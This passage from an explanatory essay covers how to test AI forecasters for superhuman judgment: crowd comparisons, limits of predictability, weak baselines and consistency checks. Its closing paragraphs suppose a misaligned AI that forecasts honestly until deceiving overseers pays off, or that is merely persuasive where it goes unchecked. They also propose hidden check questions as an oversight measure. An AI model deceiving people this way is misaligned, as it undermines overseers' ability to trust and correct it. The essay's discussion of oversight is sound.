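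A model can be equivalent to a different number of people when added to a crowd than when used alone. Suppose we already have the very large crowd, and the errors of the model that scored 0.140 have a correlation of 0.85 with the crowd's. The best blend gives the model a quarter of the weight and scores about 0.118. Alone, this model is equivalent to four people, but adding it to the crowd helps more than adding any number of people from the same pool, because they would repeat the crowd's shared errors. Anyone who reports a human equivalent should say whether it applies to the model alone or as an addition, and who the people are.

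A model's advantage over a market can also be measured in time. On ForecastBench, ten days of trading improved the market price's Brier score by about 0.0076. If a model beat the current price by that much without seeing later news, its advantage would equal about ten days of trading.

### How much room is left at the top?

Even a perfect judge can't predict every outcome. If an event's true probability is 80%, the best forecast is 80%, with an expected Brier score of 0.16. A crowd that says 70% half the time and 90% the other half has an expected score of 0.17, because being ten points off adds only 0.01. A forecaster who knew every true probability would need about 400 such questions to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant lead over the crowd.

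If most of the remaining error is chance, a much better judge will look only slightly better. Scott Alexander discusses this possibility in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an Astral Codex Ten post responding to Daniel Reeves. Reeves coauthored a 2010 study of sports results and film revenues in which prediction markets had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. He takes this as a sign that the markets, and even the simple models, may have been close to the limit of what can be predicted.

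Alexander gives odds of 70 to 30 that AIs will go far beyond the best people. He points out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches unpredictable. In the football data, the market's advantage over a simple model was half as large as the benefit of knowing the teams' records. Metaculus's professionals beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, about three times the equivalent gap in the sports study.

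That comparison shows that world events are easier to predict than sport, but not how much forecasts could still improve. Many questions about world events are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. These questions widen the gap without requiring special skill. The sports study repeated its analysis on mismatched games and still found only a small advantage for markets.

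To estimate the limit, Alexander uses three analogies on a scale where professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100:

- If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it reaches 56.
- If it improves on Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, by as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters, it reaches 65.
- If the best forecasters are as far below the limit as the best chess players appear to be, it reaches 85.

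He then imagines a market at 50% on an event that will happen, and estimates the average probability each AI would give the event. If the AIs are calibrated, even his modest-looking estimates imply large disagreements with the market.

| Forecaster | Average probability for an event that happens | Implied Brier score | Typical distance from the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 50% | 0.25 | |
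| AI with a score of 56 | 54% | 0.23 | 14 points |
| AI with a score of 65 | 56% | 0.22 | 17 points |
| AI with a score of 85 | 62% | 0.19 | 24 points |

The first AI might give 64% on some questions and 36% on others. It would be wrong about a third of the time, so the average probability it gives to events that happen is only 54%. About 300 questions would usually be enough to detect its advantage. If the room Alexander describes exists, a test of reasonable size could detect it, at least on questions where the market is very uncertain.

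The analogies are weak evidence. Alexander says he made some of the conversions by rough calculation with help from AI. We can't learn from chess how predictable elections are, and today's engines show only that the best human players are at least some distance below perfect play.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten had raised related objections in comments on an earlier post. One argued that no forecaster, however intelligent, could predict chaotic systems without perfect information. Alexander answered that we can't forecast the weather six months ahead, but we can forecast it six days ahead far better than we could in 1990. Both can be right, because forecasting has a limit but nobody knows how close we are to it. Another reader noted that people sometimes act on forecasts, which can change the outcome. For such events, the limit depends partly on who hears the forecast.

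Better information can also raise the limit. Someone who visits a factory may know things that no analysis of published news could reveal. A test of judgment should therefore give the people and the model the same information. If the model gathers its own information and wins, it may still be the more useful forecaster, but it could have won through better research rather than better judgment.

### Weak crowds

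A strong crowd may be so accurate that a better judge can't improve on it enough to stand out. Improvement is easier to show against a weaker crowd, but it is also weaker evidence of superhuman judgment. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had passed that figure by July.

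A model could have beaten the superforecasters on many of these questions just by correctly assuming that progress would be faster than they expected. AI experts would also be a better standard than superforecasters here, because Todd found the experts more accurate.

Sometimes the model and the crowd answer different questions. When Lu compared language models with a human crowd, the best model scored 0.135, but the crowd's score of 0.149 came from a different study with different questions. Lu acknowledges that such scores aren't directly comparable. Using the crowd from a third study, which scored 0.121, would have reversed the result.

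Researchers who want to claim superhuman judgment should choose the strongest available crowd before they see any results, then test the model on several subjects. They should also report how the crowd compares with simple statistical models. If the model beats the crowd only on subjects where simple statistical models also do, the result is little evidence of superhuman judgment.

### Questions that nobody can mark

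In mathematics, people can verify an answer that they could not have found. A proof-checking program such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof, so people need only confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve. If the proof solves a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, the model has done something their combined efforts had not. This is true regardless of how the model found the proof or how often it failed before.

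Judgments can rarely be proved right. If a model gives a policy a 70% chance of preventing a war, no single outcome can show that the estimate was correct. If the government rejects the policy, nobody will find out whether it would have worked. If the question is about 2060, the answer will come too late to be useful.

Researchers can still look for contradictions between related answers, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested chess engines, forecasting models and models that made legal decisions in this way. One chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast sports records that got better and then worse again, and a model acting as a judge granted bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

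FiveThirtyNine made a similar mistake. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a reader reported that it gave Iran a 35% chance of possessing a nuclear weapon before 2030 but a 30% chance before 2040. The period before 2040 includes the period before 2030, so the second probability can't be lower. At least one forecast must be wrong by 2.5 percentage points or more. Changing both to 32.5% would give a better total Brier score whatever happened.

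However, the repair would improve the total score only slightly, in some cases by about 0.001. A program could remove such contradictions automatically without learning anything about Iran, and the revised forecasts would pass this test even if the true chance were 2% or 90%. Consistency tests can therefore prove that a model made an error, but they can't show that a consistent model has good judgment. Failing one doesn't rule out superhuman ability either, since the inconsistent chess engine was still far stronger than any person.

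Evidence of superhuman judgment matters for overseeing AI because people may come to rely on models for judgments they can't check, such as whether a plan is safe. A good record on questions with known outcomes is useful evidence only if the model behaves the same way on questions people can't check. Training might make a model accurate where it gets feedback but merely persuasive elsewhere. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, could steer people with false forecasts. Such an AI would have a reason to forecast honestly until deceiving people became worthwhile.

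If a model encompasses human judgment, people who overrule it will make its forecasts less accurate on average. But they may be the only protection against a model that misleads them on a few important questions, and average accuracy doesn't measure the value of that protection. Overseers could mix in hard-to-distinguish questions whose answers they will later learn, and have people answer a random sample of them without seeing the model's forecasts. If those people's answers began to improve on the model's, overseers would have a reason to investigate.
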